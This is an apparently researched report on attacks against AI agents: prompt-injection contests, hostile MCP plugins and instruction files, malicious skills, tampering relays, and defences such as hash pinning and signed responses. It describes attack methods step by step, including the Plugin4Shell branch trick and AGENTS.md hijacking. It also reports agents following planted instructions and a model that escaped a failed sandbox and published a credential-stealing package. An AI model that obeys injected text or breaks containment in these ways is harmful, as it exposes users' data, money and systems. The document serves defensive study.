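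Many of the attacks were variations on a few ideas. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. A model's resistance depended more on which company trained it than on how capable it was. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the link was not statistically significant.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection. The report also describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on finished products. Such a contest can show how much protection comes from the filters and other software around a model, which the first competition deliberately left out.

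### One attempt or two hundred

AI companies publish their own injection tests in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The results depend heavily on how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

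Someone could set that 57.1% beside the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition and conclude that the newer model was over a hundred times worse. But 0.5% is the chance for one attempt. If *p* is that chance and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 200, this gives

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

or 63%, slightly above the figure for the newer model. The tests used different scenarios and attackers, so this doesn't show which model is safer.

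Attempts aren't independent, and the formula usually overestimates the danger. Participants in the competition made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of 37 scenarios. The formula predicts that they would break about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13, or 35%. The pattern was the same for Opus 4.6, where 17.8% of attempts succeeded. Eight independent attempts at that rate would have reached 79%, but the real attacks needed far more. Attackers break some scenarios quickly and fail at others after hundreds of attempts. An average is therefore a poor guide to the shop's own agent, which could be one of the easy cases.

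Even a rate with a stated number of attempts can be ambiguous. Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to attack this way. If it is the average for a single attempt, the formula gives an attacker with 200 attempts a chance of up to

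1 − 0.9959^200 ≈ 0.56

or 56%. The improvement over the older model is about fivefold per attempt on the second reading, but it would shrink to less than twofold over 200 independent attempts, because the older model's figure can't rise above 100%.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, had the lowest attack rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests, its scores fell between those of two earlier models.

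In their Gemini tests, Shi and colleagues scored only the best attack text that an automated search had found. Their results are relevant to an attacker who can practise in private and attack once, while the success rate after 200 attempts is relevant to one who can keep trying on the real target.

The shop can partly control which kind of attacker it faces. A customer who hides instructions in delivery notes has to place an order for each attempt, and the shop can close the account after the first attempt it notices. A public error-reporting key lets a stranger make thousands of attempts for free.

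### Use by criminals

Attackers have stolen money by sending text to agents. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (4 May 2026) describes an attack on Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an agent that can move cryptocurrency. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and the agents transferred 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000.

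The entry is an AI-generated summary, not a first-hand investigation, and it doesn't identify which agent decoded the message. If Grok decoded it and Bankrbot took the decoded text as an order from the wallet's owner, then Grok acted as a translator and Bankrbot as a confused deputy. A filter searching the original post for words about payments would have found only dots and dashes. The OECD points to weaknesses in both the wallet's permissions and the handling of prompts. A limit on transfers could have prevented most of the loss even if both agents had misread the message.

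Well-documented cases like this are still scarce, and few incidents were on record when OWASP published its 2026 list. Criminals may have easier methods, such as stolen passwords, but some victims may not know what happened. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack in the competition, about a quarter of the harmful actions it took met the organisers' standards for hiding them from the user.

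## How an approved plugin turns hostile

Even if the shop's developers read every tool description in the weather plugin, test it for a week and find nothing wrong, the owner can later change the plugin, sell it or lose control of it. The shop's approval usually carries over to the new version.

### From publication to update

| Step | What someone usually checks | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
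| Publication | The publisher's account | Who controls the account, and what they want |
| Review | One version of the code and descriptions | Every later version |
| Installation | The plugin's name and version | The files behind that name |
| Approval | The tool descriptions, if the application shows them | The descriptions, and what the tools do |
| Update | Often nothing | Everything |

Public registries such as npm and Python's PyPI let almost anyone publish packages. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security evaluation whose isolation had failed, Claude Mythos 5 found set-up instructions that named a nonexistent Python package. The model wrote the package, added code that steals passwords, got around PyPI's email and phone checks and published it, while treating the exercise as a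 simulation. PyPI's defences removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

Plugin marketplaces may review what they list, but a review covers only one version. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a new version can arrive without the user approving it. If a plugin runs on its owner's server, the user installs little more than the server's address, and the owner can change the code at any time without sending an update.

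### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025, Invariant Labs used the term "rug pull" for an attack in which a server changes its tools after the user has approved them. Six days later, its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated one. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a hostile server whose only tool returned a random fact of the day. When the user approved the tool, its description was a single harmless line.

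The second time the hostile server started, it supplied a different description, with an instruction to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history. Cursor did not ask for approval again. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker along with the history, without calling the fact tool. WhatsApp's encryption couldn't prevent this because the agent had permission to read the chats.

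Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the window showed only a phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong, and a text that seemed to read "Hi". The stolen history was far to the right, after a long run of spaces, and the window had no visible scrollbar.

A hostile server can also show the new description only during one hour or to one group of users, so an investigator who requests it later may see only the harmless one. Invariant Labs gives no success rate for the attack. In a second experiment, the researchers sent the instructions in an ordinary WhatsApp message instead of using a hostile server. They got the user's contacts but found this method slightly harder, perhaps because models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. An attacker may therefore find it worthwhile to run a plugin.

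### One added line in postmark-mcp

A real case followed in September 2025. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software, and its official MCP server lets agents send email through it. A developer known as phanpak copied the official code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". The Hacker News (2025) reports that version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, contained hostile code. According to the security firm Koi, which discovered the code, phanpak had added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

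Koi describes a tool that worked perfectly for 15 versions and warns that such a tool can gain users' trust over months before it turns hostile. However, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives the upload date as 15 September, two days before the hostile version. If that is right, people trusted the package mainly because of Postmark's name.

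OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, listed the package as malicious on 26 September, about nine days after the hostile version came out. Phanpak deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but it stayed on users' computers and kept copying emails.

Nobody knows how many users lost data. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email company, reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. That total may include the earlier, harmless versions, and one developer can download a package several times, so the estimate of 300 organisations could be much too high.

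### Why hostile code and hostile text need different checks

Postmark-mcp leaked email through its own code, without giving the model a hostile instruction. The model asked the tool to send an email to the right person, and the tool's code added another recipient. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked the email. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the hostile server's code stole nothing itself, and the attack worked only because the model followed the new tool description.

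| Check | Added line in postmark-mcp | New description in the WhatsApp demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the tool descriptions | Finds nothing | Can catch it, if someone reads the new version |
| Comparing the code with the previous version | Can catch it | Can catch it only if the description is in the code the user receives |
| A model that resists injection | No help | Can refuse |
| Showing the user the full inputs of each call | Finds nothing, because the code adds the recipient later | Can reveal the changed number and the chat history |
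| Limiting who can receive messages | Can block the copy | Can block the message |

Traditional malware scanners compare files with the signatures of known threats, so they are poor at catching hostile text. Google Cloud reports that malicious settings and instruction files often trigger no detection because they are correctly written. Google uses an AI system to work out what such a file would make a developer's software do. This can catch an attack with no known signature, but it also exposes another model to the attacker's text, which might mislead it.

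### Version pinning and hash checks

A developer can avoid unexpected updates by pinning a plugin, which means telling the software to keep using a particular version. But a version number doesn't show whether the files are the ones someone reviewed. To check that, the software needs a hash, a short value calculated from the files' contents.

For example, suppose a refund plugin consists of one word, "card", which determines how the shop pays refunds. A toy hash could multiply each letter's place in the alphabet by its position in the word and add the results:

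card: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 18 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 75

A reviewer approves the plugin, and the marketplace records 75. If an attacker later changes the word to "cash", the hash becomes

cash: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 19 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 94

and software that recalculates it will refuse to install the plugin. This toy hash is easy to fool, since "abrd" also gives 75. Cryptographers design real hash functions to make it impractical to find a second file that matches.

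### Plugin4Shell

A marketplace for coding agents reviews one commit of a plugin, which is a snapshot of its code saved in the version-control program Git. It then pins the plugin to that commit by recording the 40-character hash that identifies it. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the approved commit but never checked that they had received it.

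*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains how an attacker could replace the code of a plugin that was approved by its commit hash. Git allows a branch, which is a separate line of work, to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. If a branch and a commit match the same name, Git chooses the branch. Someone who controls the plugin's repository, where its code is stored, can therefore name a branch after the approved hash, fill it with hostile code and make it the default branch. The agent then installs the hostile code and reports that it has installed the approved version.

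Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw. It downloaded the right commit, but a branch with a special name could make it switch to other files before installation.

An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository, either as its owner or by taking it over, could use an automatic update to replace the harmless plugin with hostile code. Victims did not have to click anything, and the code had all the permissions of the employee running the agent. Companies that had carefully reviewed and pinned their plugins were also exposed.

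The agents needed only one more line of code, which would compare the commit on disk with the approved hash and stop if they differed. Trent writes that AIR reported the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. When Constantin wrote on 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

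Marketplaces could not have solved the problem, because the agent selects which files to install. They could accept only plugins hosted on sites that reject branch names resembling hashes, which in practice means GitHub, but this would not stop the attack on Gemini CLI. AIR, which runs its own marketplace, calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability affecting AI agents. That seems exaggerated, since postmark-mcp reached victims through npm a year earlier.

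### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also follow instructions in text files in the folder where they start. Developers use these files to explain, for example, how to test a project. Codex and several other agents read AGENTS.md, while Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Marketplaces usually don't review these files, so the user's trust in the folder takes the place of approval.

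In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a hostile AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like a long set of engineering guidelines, but a section near the end contained an instruction to install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever's software stopped the agent before it installed the package.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a text file to Downloads under any name without the user clicking anything, so a website could have put it there. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried this in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file and displayed a notification, while Brave asked the user first. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but they don't treat a text file as a program.

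The researchers then tested whether agents would follow such files. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers opened Codex in Downloads and gave it any task, it first added an MCP server to its own settings, and starting that server ran the attacker's command. This worked in more than 90% of attempts. Because the settings apply to the whole computer, the command would run again in later sessions in any folder.

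Most of these attempts used a harmless program that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. It is also unclear how much damage the original attack would have done, because the planted file used a macOS command, while David writes that the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows.

Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different file for it. The file presented a settings change as a switch to a company's internal gateway, and Claude Code made the change about half of the time. It then sent its requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's, along with the user's login token, which works like a password. The server could also answer in place of the model, as a hostile relay can. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that the researchers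 ran commands within the same session about a fifth of the time when they used a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the research, though both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Both companies could add protections, although Forever Security argues that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch" because the agents did what their makers intended. An agent could refuse to follow instruction files in Downloads, or ask the user before following one for the first time. Codex could also require approval before it changes settings for the whole computer. Claude Code normally asks before a change like the one in the test, which is probably one reason it was harder to attack.

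About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but these customers are companies, so the figure is not the share of all developers who do so. The researchers also measured what happens once the file is in place and the user starts an agent there, but not how often both conditions occur together.

Deleting the file leaves the changed settings in place, and the attacker may still have the login token, so the user also has to restore the settings and replace the token. Trent reports that the Shai-Hulud family of worms also adds commands to coding agents' settings, and that these commands can remain after the user removes the infected package.

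### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that prepares an agent for a particular kind of task, so it can carry both hostile text and hostile code. Trent summarises two attempts to measure how many skills are dangerous. The security company Snyk found at least one critical problem in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. A later study of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%.

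The two figures differ so much partly because Snyk's count of critical problems includes passwords that careless authors left in files, while the later study counted only skills confirmed as malicious. The lower figure may miss some well-hidden attacks, but it is the better estimate of how many authors are hostile.

If a developer picked 20 skills at random, the chance of getting at least one of the confirmed malicious ones would be

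1 − (1 − 0.0016)^20 ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Developers don't choose at random, however. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157 skills and imitated well-known brands, so someone searching for a famous name may face a higher risk. In another campaign, called ClawHavoc, attackers filled a marketplace with skills whose instructions led agents to install a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

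The harm a malicious skill can do also depends on how widely it is installed. AIR built a malicious skill as an experiment and reports that it gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The firm also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. An attacker who takes over a repository doesn't have to attract users, because the skill already has them.

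### What signing, pinning, renewed approval and review miss

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key released a file and that nobody has changed it since. If the shop had accepted only email plugins signed by Postmark, it would have rejected phanpak's copy. But accepting any valid signature would not have protected the shop, because phanpak could have signed the hostile version too. Signatures also don't help when someone steals an honest developer's key or the developer turns dishonest.

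Pinning with a hash check would have protected anyone who stayed on an earlier version of postmark-mcp, but someone who first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the hostile code. NVIDIA recommends pinning exact versions of a project's dependencies and watching AGENTS.md files for unexpected changes. Watching the files would reveal a change to a project's existing file, but a new file in Downloads has no earlier version to compare it with.

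Pinning is weakest for plugins that run on their owners' servers. Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash of each tool description and checking it before using the tool. This would have caught the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration. But if phanpak had run the email tool on a server, the line added to its code would not have changed its description, and users could not have inspected the code.

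An application can also ask for approval again whenever a tool's description changes. It should show what is new, since few people will reread the whole description to find one added sentence. An agent with 50 tools whose descriptions each change four times a year would produce 200 requests a year. To reduce that number, the application could skip changes to spelling and punctuation. Asking again would not help if the tool's code became hostile while its description stayed the same, because no request would be triggered.

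A marketplace can examine a plugin's code and text before anyone installs it, but its rating may not tell buyers what they want to know. skills.sh's *whatsapp-mcp* (2026) shows a "medium" risk rating from an automated Snyk audit on 4 April 2026. Snyk gave it that rating because the skill reads messages from strangers, which could contain instructions. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether the skill's author is honest, and it can't cover changes made after the audit.

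Waiting before installing new versions would help with some of these gaps. If the shop had accepted only versions at least two weeks old, it would have avoided the hostile postmark-mcp, which OSV listed after nine days. Waiting works only if someone else finds the attack in time, though automated scanners can find one before it harms anyone. Waiting also delays security fixes, such as those for Plugin4Shell. The shop could make an exception for urgent fixes, but an attacker can call any update urgent. The shop's developers should therefore confirm the urgency with a source other than the publisher.

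## Relays between the agent and the model

A relay receives everything that passes between the agent software and the model, whereas a plugin receives only the calls meant for it. The relay's operator can also change the text in either direction.

### Why developers use relays

Each model provider has its own accounts, prices and data format. A relay, also called a router or gateway, lets developers reach them all through one address and one API key. A developer can then switch models by changing a setting, or fall back on a second provider when the first one fails. OpenRouter sells this as a service, while LiteLLM is open-source software that companies can run themselves.

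*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes an informal market in which a network of vendors sells developers in China deeply discounted access to American models, which are otherwise restricted or unavailable there.

Adding a relay is easy because most agents let the user type in its address. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and found 25 agents and similar tools for which a custom relay would make sense. Of these, 23 accepted the user's own key or a custom address. An attacker can use the same setting, as happened when the planted AGENTS.md file redirected Claude Code to the researchers' server.

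### Why encryption does not protect the text

An encrypted web connection protects text between its two ends. A relay uses two such connections, one from the agent software to the relay and another from the relay to the provider. The relay decrypts each request, chooses a provider and encrypts the request again, so it has the full text unencrypted. It doesn't have to break any encryption, because the shop set it as the destination. Checking the relay's certificate would confirm only that the shop has reached the right relay.

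A developer may not know how many relays sit between their agent and the model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller gets it from a wholesaler, which uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter forwards the request to the company running the model. Each of these four can read and change everything that passes through it, but the developer chose only the reseller.

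### Changing the request and changing the response

A relay that changes the request can add text to the model's context, including among the developer's own instructions, which models learn to rank above everything else. This gives the relay an advantage over an attacker who plants a sentence in a document. The attack still works only if the model follows the added text, and it may refuse.

A relay that changes the model's response, for example by replacing the shop's order lookup with a refund, doesn't need the model to follow a hostile instruction.

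| What the relay does | What the attack then depends on | Would a model that resists injection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds text to the request | The model following it | Yes |
| Replaces a tool call in the response | The agent software executing it | No |
| Copies passwords or customer data | Nothing further | No |
| Sends the request to a cheaper model | Nobody noticing the difference | No, because the shop no longer gets that model |

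Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, looked for signs of such changes in 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They sent identical requests to the relays and to the official services. For one request, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported just over 4,400. Five relays reported surpluses of 4,200 to 60,000 tokens. A relay that added its own instructions to every request would produce a fixed surplus like this, but so would one that misreported its token counts. At least one of the five charged for the extra tokens.

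The instructions a relay adds aren't necessarily hostile. The relay that added the most text seems to wrap each request in a coding agent's standard instructions. But if the shop used this relay, its agent's context would contain thousands of words that nobody at the shop had read.

Wu and colleagues also compared the relays' answers to factual and reasoning questions with the official service's. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official prices gave different answers on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. The difference between the price groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the test can't distinguish a substituted model from changed instructions. Models differ enormously in how well they resist poisoned tool descriptions, so if a relay did secretly substitute a model, the shop could lose most of the resistance of the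 model it had paid for.

Wu and colleagues found no injected code in 3,332 answers to programming requests. Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one relay, even though the requests had forbidden tool calls. The official services never did this. The calls named a dummy tool that does nothing, and none appeared when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. It is unclear whether the relays added the calls or the models behind them ignored the ban. Either way, agent software should reject calls it has forbidden and not rely on the relay to pass the ban on.

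### Relays from informal markets

In an earlier study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for dishonest relays where they seemed most likely. They bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back, and watched what happened. They also let the relays see planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, to see whether anyone would use them.

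| What happened | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Relay changed a tool call to run an attacker's code | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Someone used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 (4.25%) |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 (0.25%) |

Nine of the 428 relays, or 2.1%, injected malicious code. The higher rate among paid relays means little because it rests on one case in 28, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 18%. The wallet held less than $50, but whoever took the money couldn't have known that the key belonged to researchers.

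The true numbers for these relays could be higher. Liu and colleagues counted a relay as stealing credentials only if someone used the credentials, so they would have missed an operator who just stored them. Two relays injected code only under certain conditions, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one of them behaved normally for the first 50 requests. A company that tests a relay for an afternoon and finds nothing wrong therefore has little evidence that the relay is safe.

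The study covered resold and free access, mostly from Chinese-language sources. It left out services for large companies and didn't test OpenRouter or LiteLLM, so these rates don't describe established gateways. Most of the free relays ran one of two open-source templates, and if some also shared an operator, the 400 would amount to fewer independent cases. An established company is less likely to tamper deliberately than a stranger giving away access to expensive models, because it has contracts and a reputation to lose, but these don't make its relay harder to break into.

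The later result from Wu and colleagues, who found no injected code, is compatible with this one. If 2.1% of relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain none with probability

(1 − 0.021)^20 ≈ 0.65

or 65%. They also chose a more respectable group, with public prices, English websites and payment by card or PayPal, and their requests contained no passwords and executed no tools.

An honest relay can pass traffic to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon ran through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking its user. Whoever controlled the decoys could have run commands on those users' computers, though the users had presumably never heard of these relays.

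### The LiteLLM compromise

A company that runs its own relay instead of relying on an outside operator still has to trust the software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of the relay software LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python registry. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. They contained code that searched the computer for cloud keys, database passwords and login keys, then sent what it found to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

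The attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code for known flaws. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy without pinning it to a version, and ran it in the same environment that held the long-lived keys for publishing new releases. Once Trivy was compromised, it could read those keys. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a wider campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March and also reached packages on npm.

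PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. So Help Net Security seems to be mistaken in attributing it to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's public package in place of a private one with the same name.

InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. As with postmark-mcp, the number of victims is probably much lower. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were not affected because the image pins the versions of everything it contains.

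In these accounts, the hostile code stole credentials, which it could have done from almost any package. None of them describes it changing a tool call. But the attackers had altered the program that handles every request and response, so they could also have rewritten the model's answers. The shop would then have been running a hostile relay on its own server, under a name it had good reason to trust.

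Accidental flaws in a relay's code can also expose its keys. In August 2026, LiteLLM fixed a flaw that let any user with a valid login make the relay send its provider keys to an address the user chose. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* lists it among eleven LiteLLM flaws that were added to a Python security database on 1 October.

### Readable text and executable fields

Luo and colleagues set out why agents accept a changed response. They split a response *r* into two parts:

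r = (x, c)

where *x* is the text a person reads and *c* is the field the agent software executes, such as a tool call. For the shop, a changed response might look like this:

| | Readable text *x* | Executable field *c* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model wrote | I'll check your order. | Look up order 4417 |
| What the agent software receives | I'll check your order. | Refund order 4417 |

The software acts on *c* alone. It checks that *c* has a valid format and that the tool exists, and the refund call passes both checks. It also needs to check whether the model produced *c*, but it doesn't. That check is hardly needed on a direct connection to the provider, because nobody in between can change the field. Developers then added relays without adding the check. Liu and colleagues sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and none of the programs verified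 where the calls came from.

Luo and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using a relay they controlled. On the Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of tasks for agents in ten different jobs, changing the model's response redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection in the user's request and 28.1% for injection through tool results. On AgentDojo, the relay attack succeeded 72.5% of the time, and the agent still completed about half of its users' tasks. Under prompt injection, the agent completed only 11.4% of them, so a user would be more likely to notice the attack.

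Luo and colleagues warn that the comparison between the 89.1% and 42.6% success rates is "not like-for-like", so the gap does not show that one attack is twice as strong as the other. An injection has to get past the model's training to refuse. The relay skips that step, so its success rate does not measure how well the model resists.

The coding tests used real bugs from Django, a framework for building websites, and exercises from the APPS collection. The relay put a security weakness into the model's code. Public tests then checked whether the code worked, and a hidden test checked whether it was secure. In the APPS column, the insecure share covers only solutions that passed the public tests.

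| Condition | Django: passed public tests | Django: insecure | APPS: passed public tests | APPS: insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Relay changes the request | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Relay changes the response | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

The APPS result is clearer than the Django result. Almost every solution that worked was also insecure, and the pass rate fell by only three points, so a developer who relied on the tests would have accepted the code. The paper's introduction describes the Django result as 69.0% insecure "with public tests still passing", but that can't be true of every case, because only 51.7% of the patches passed. The Django figures also come from just 12 bugs, each tried with five models.

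Changing the request failed completely on APPS, but on ASB it redirected the agent in 98.9% of cases, more often than changing the response did. A hostile relay can use whichever method suits the task, which is a reason to protect both requests and responses.

### What coding agents do with altered responses

In July 2026, Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether widely used agents would stop an altered tool call (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026). They wrote 400 malicious calls that ran hostile code, planted bugs, stole data or installed bad packages. They inserted each call into recorded sessions of three programming tasks, giving 1,200 attempts per combination of settings. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of them.

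The agents' own safety settings didn't help either. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent should only read files, but this restriction is an instruction to the model, and the relay acts after the model has answered. Some agents ask a second model to review risky actions, but that request goes through the same relay, which could change the verdict too.

The 0% rate follows largely from the experiment's set-up rather than from the four products themselves. The researchers wanted to study automatic execution, so they left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves each action and might have refused some of the calls. In the decoy sessions described above, though, nine in ten users had switched such approvals off.

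Users would also have had trouble noticing the attacks from their results, because the share of programming tasks that Claude Code completed fell by between 0.9 and 7.3 percentage points across the four models it ran on.

Fu and colleagues then added two defences. A list of permitted web domains and packages blocked 31 to 44% of the malicious calls. Review by a separate model, reached directly and not through the relay, blocked 39 to 64%, depending on the reviewer and on how the relay had changed the response. Between 9 and 53% of what the reviewers blocked was harmless. The reviewers missed some malicious calls because the agent never sent them edits to existing files. Such edits made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, so even a perfect reviewer could have blocked only 88%.

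Liu and colleagues got a much better result from a similar list, which blocked every attack in their basic test and 1% of harmless commands. Their attacks all fetched something from an unlisted domain or installed an unlisted package, whereas many of Fu and colleagues' attacks wrote bad code into a file. An attacker who knew about the list also got past it every time. Such a list takes few resources and stops careless attackers, but it filters calls by what they do and doesn't show who wrote them.

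### How a provider could sign its responses

Email has had a version of this problem for decades, because a message may pass through several mail servers before it arrives. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets the sender's server sign the body and selected headers with a private key. The recipient's server looks up the public key under the sender's domain name and uses it to check the signature. The servers in between can read the message and pass it on, but if they change a signed part, the check fails.

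Luo and colleagues built sign-c, which does the same for tool calls. A signing program sits in front of the model, and a small verifying program runs next to the agent.

1. The signing program takes the fields that determine what the agent will do: each tool call's identifier, name and arguments, their order, and the reason the model stopped writing. It puts them into a standard form, written κ(c), so that differences in spacing or field order disappear.
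2. It calculates a hash *H* of that standard form and another of the request *q* that the model received. It combines them with the session *s* and the turn *t* into a short record, b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩.
3. It signs *b* with the provider's private key and attaches the signature to the response.
4. The relay forwards the response. It can read the tool call but has no key with which to sign a different one.
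5. The verifying program rebuilds *b* from the request it sent and the call it received, then checks the signature with the provider's public key. If anything differs, it discards the call before the agent can act.

If the relay turned the shop's order lookup into a refund, H(κ(c)) would change and the signature would no longer match. Including the session and turn stops the relay from reusing a refund call that the provider signed last week. The hash of the request exposes changes made on the way to the provider, since the provider would have signed a different request from the one the shop sent.

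The signature covers a standard form of the response because relays often rearrange the raw text for harmless reasons, which would invalidate a signature over that text. A relay could also delete the signature, making it look as if the provider doesn't sign its responses. The verifying program therefore has to be configured beforehand to expect a signature, and it has to get the public key by a route the relay doesn't control, for example as part of its own installation.

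Signing and checking took 2.97 milliseconds for a typical response, while the model took 17,796 milliseconds to write it:

2.97 ÷ 17,796 ≈ 0.000167

or 0.0167%. The percentage is so small partly because the model was slow. For an answer that takes half a second it would be about 0.6%, which is still hard to notice. The system rejected every altered call in the tests and none of 694 genuine responses. Those tests covered changes in spacing and field order, but not relays that convert one provider's format into another's. Since conversion is one of the main reasons to use a relay, false alarms may be more common in practice.

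A signature proves that the model wrote the tool call, but not that the call is a good idea. If a customer's hidden instruction causes the model to pay a refund, the provider will sign that refund like any other. sign-c also leaves the readable text unsigned, so a relay could still falsely tell a customer that the shop has refused a refund. Guan (2026) proposes a signed record that covers the complete response, including this text, but more of the honest changes relays make would then count as tampering. Signing also doesn't stop the relay from copying what it reads, so sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts everything in the message except the fields the relay needs, such as the name of the model.

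### Whether any provider signs responses now

No major provider appears to sign its replies. Liu and colleagues found none in April 2026, and in November Wu and colleagues wrote that the ordinary relay services they tested didn't support signatures. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks the company to sign every reply so that relays can't alter it. Luo and colleagues ran their signing program on their own relay, so their results show that signing adds little overhead, but not whether anyone will offer it.

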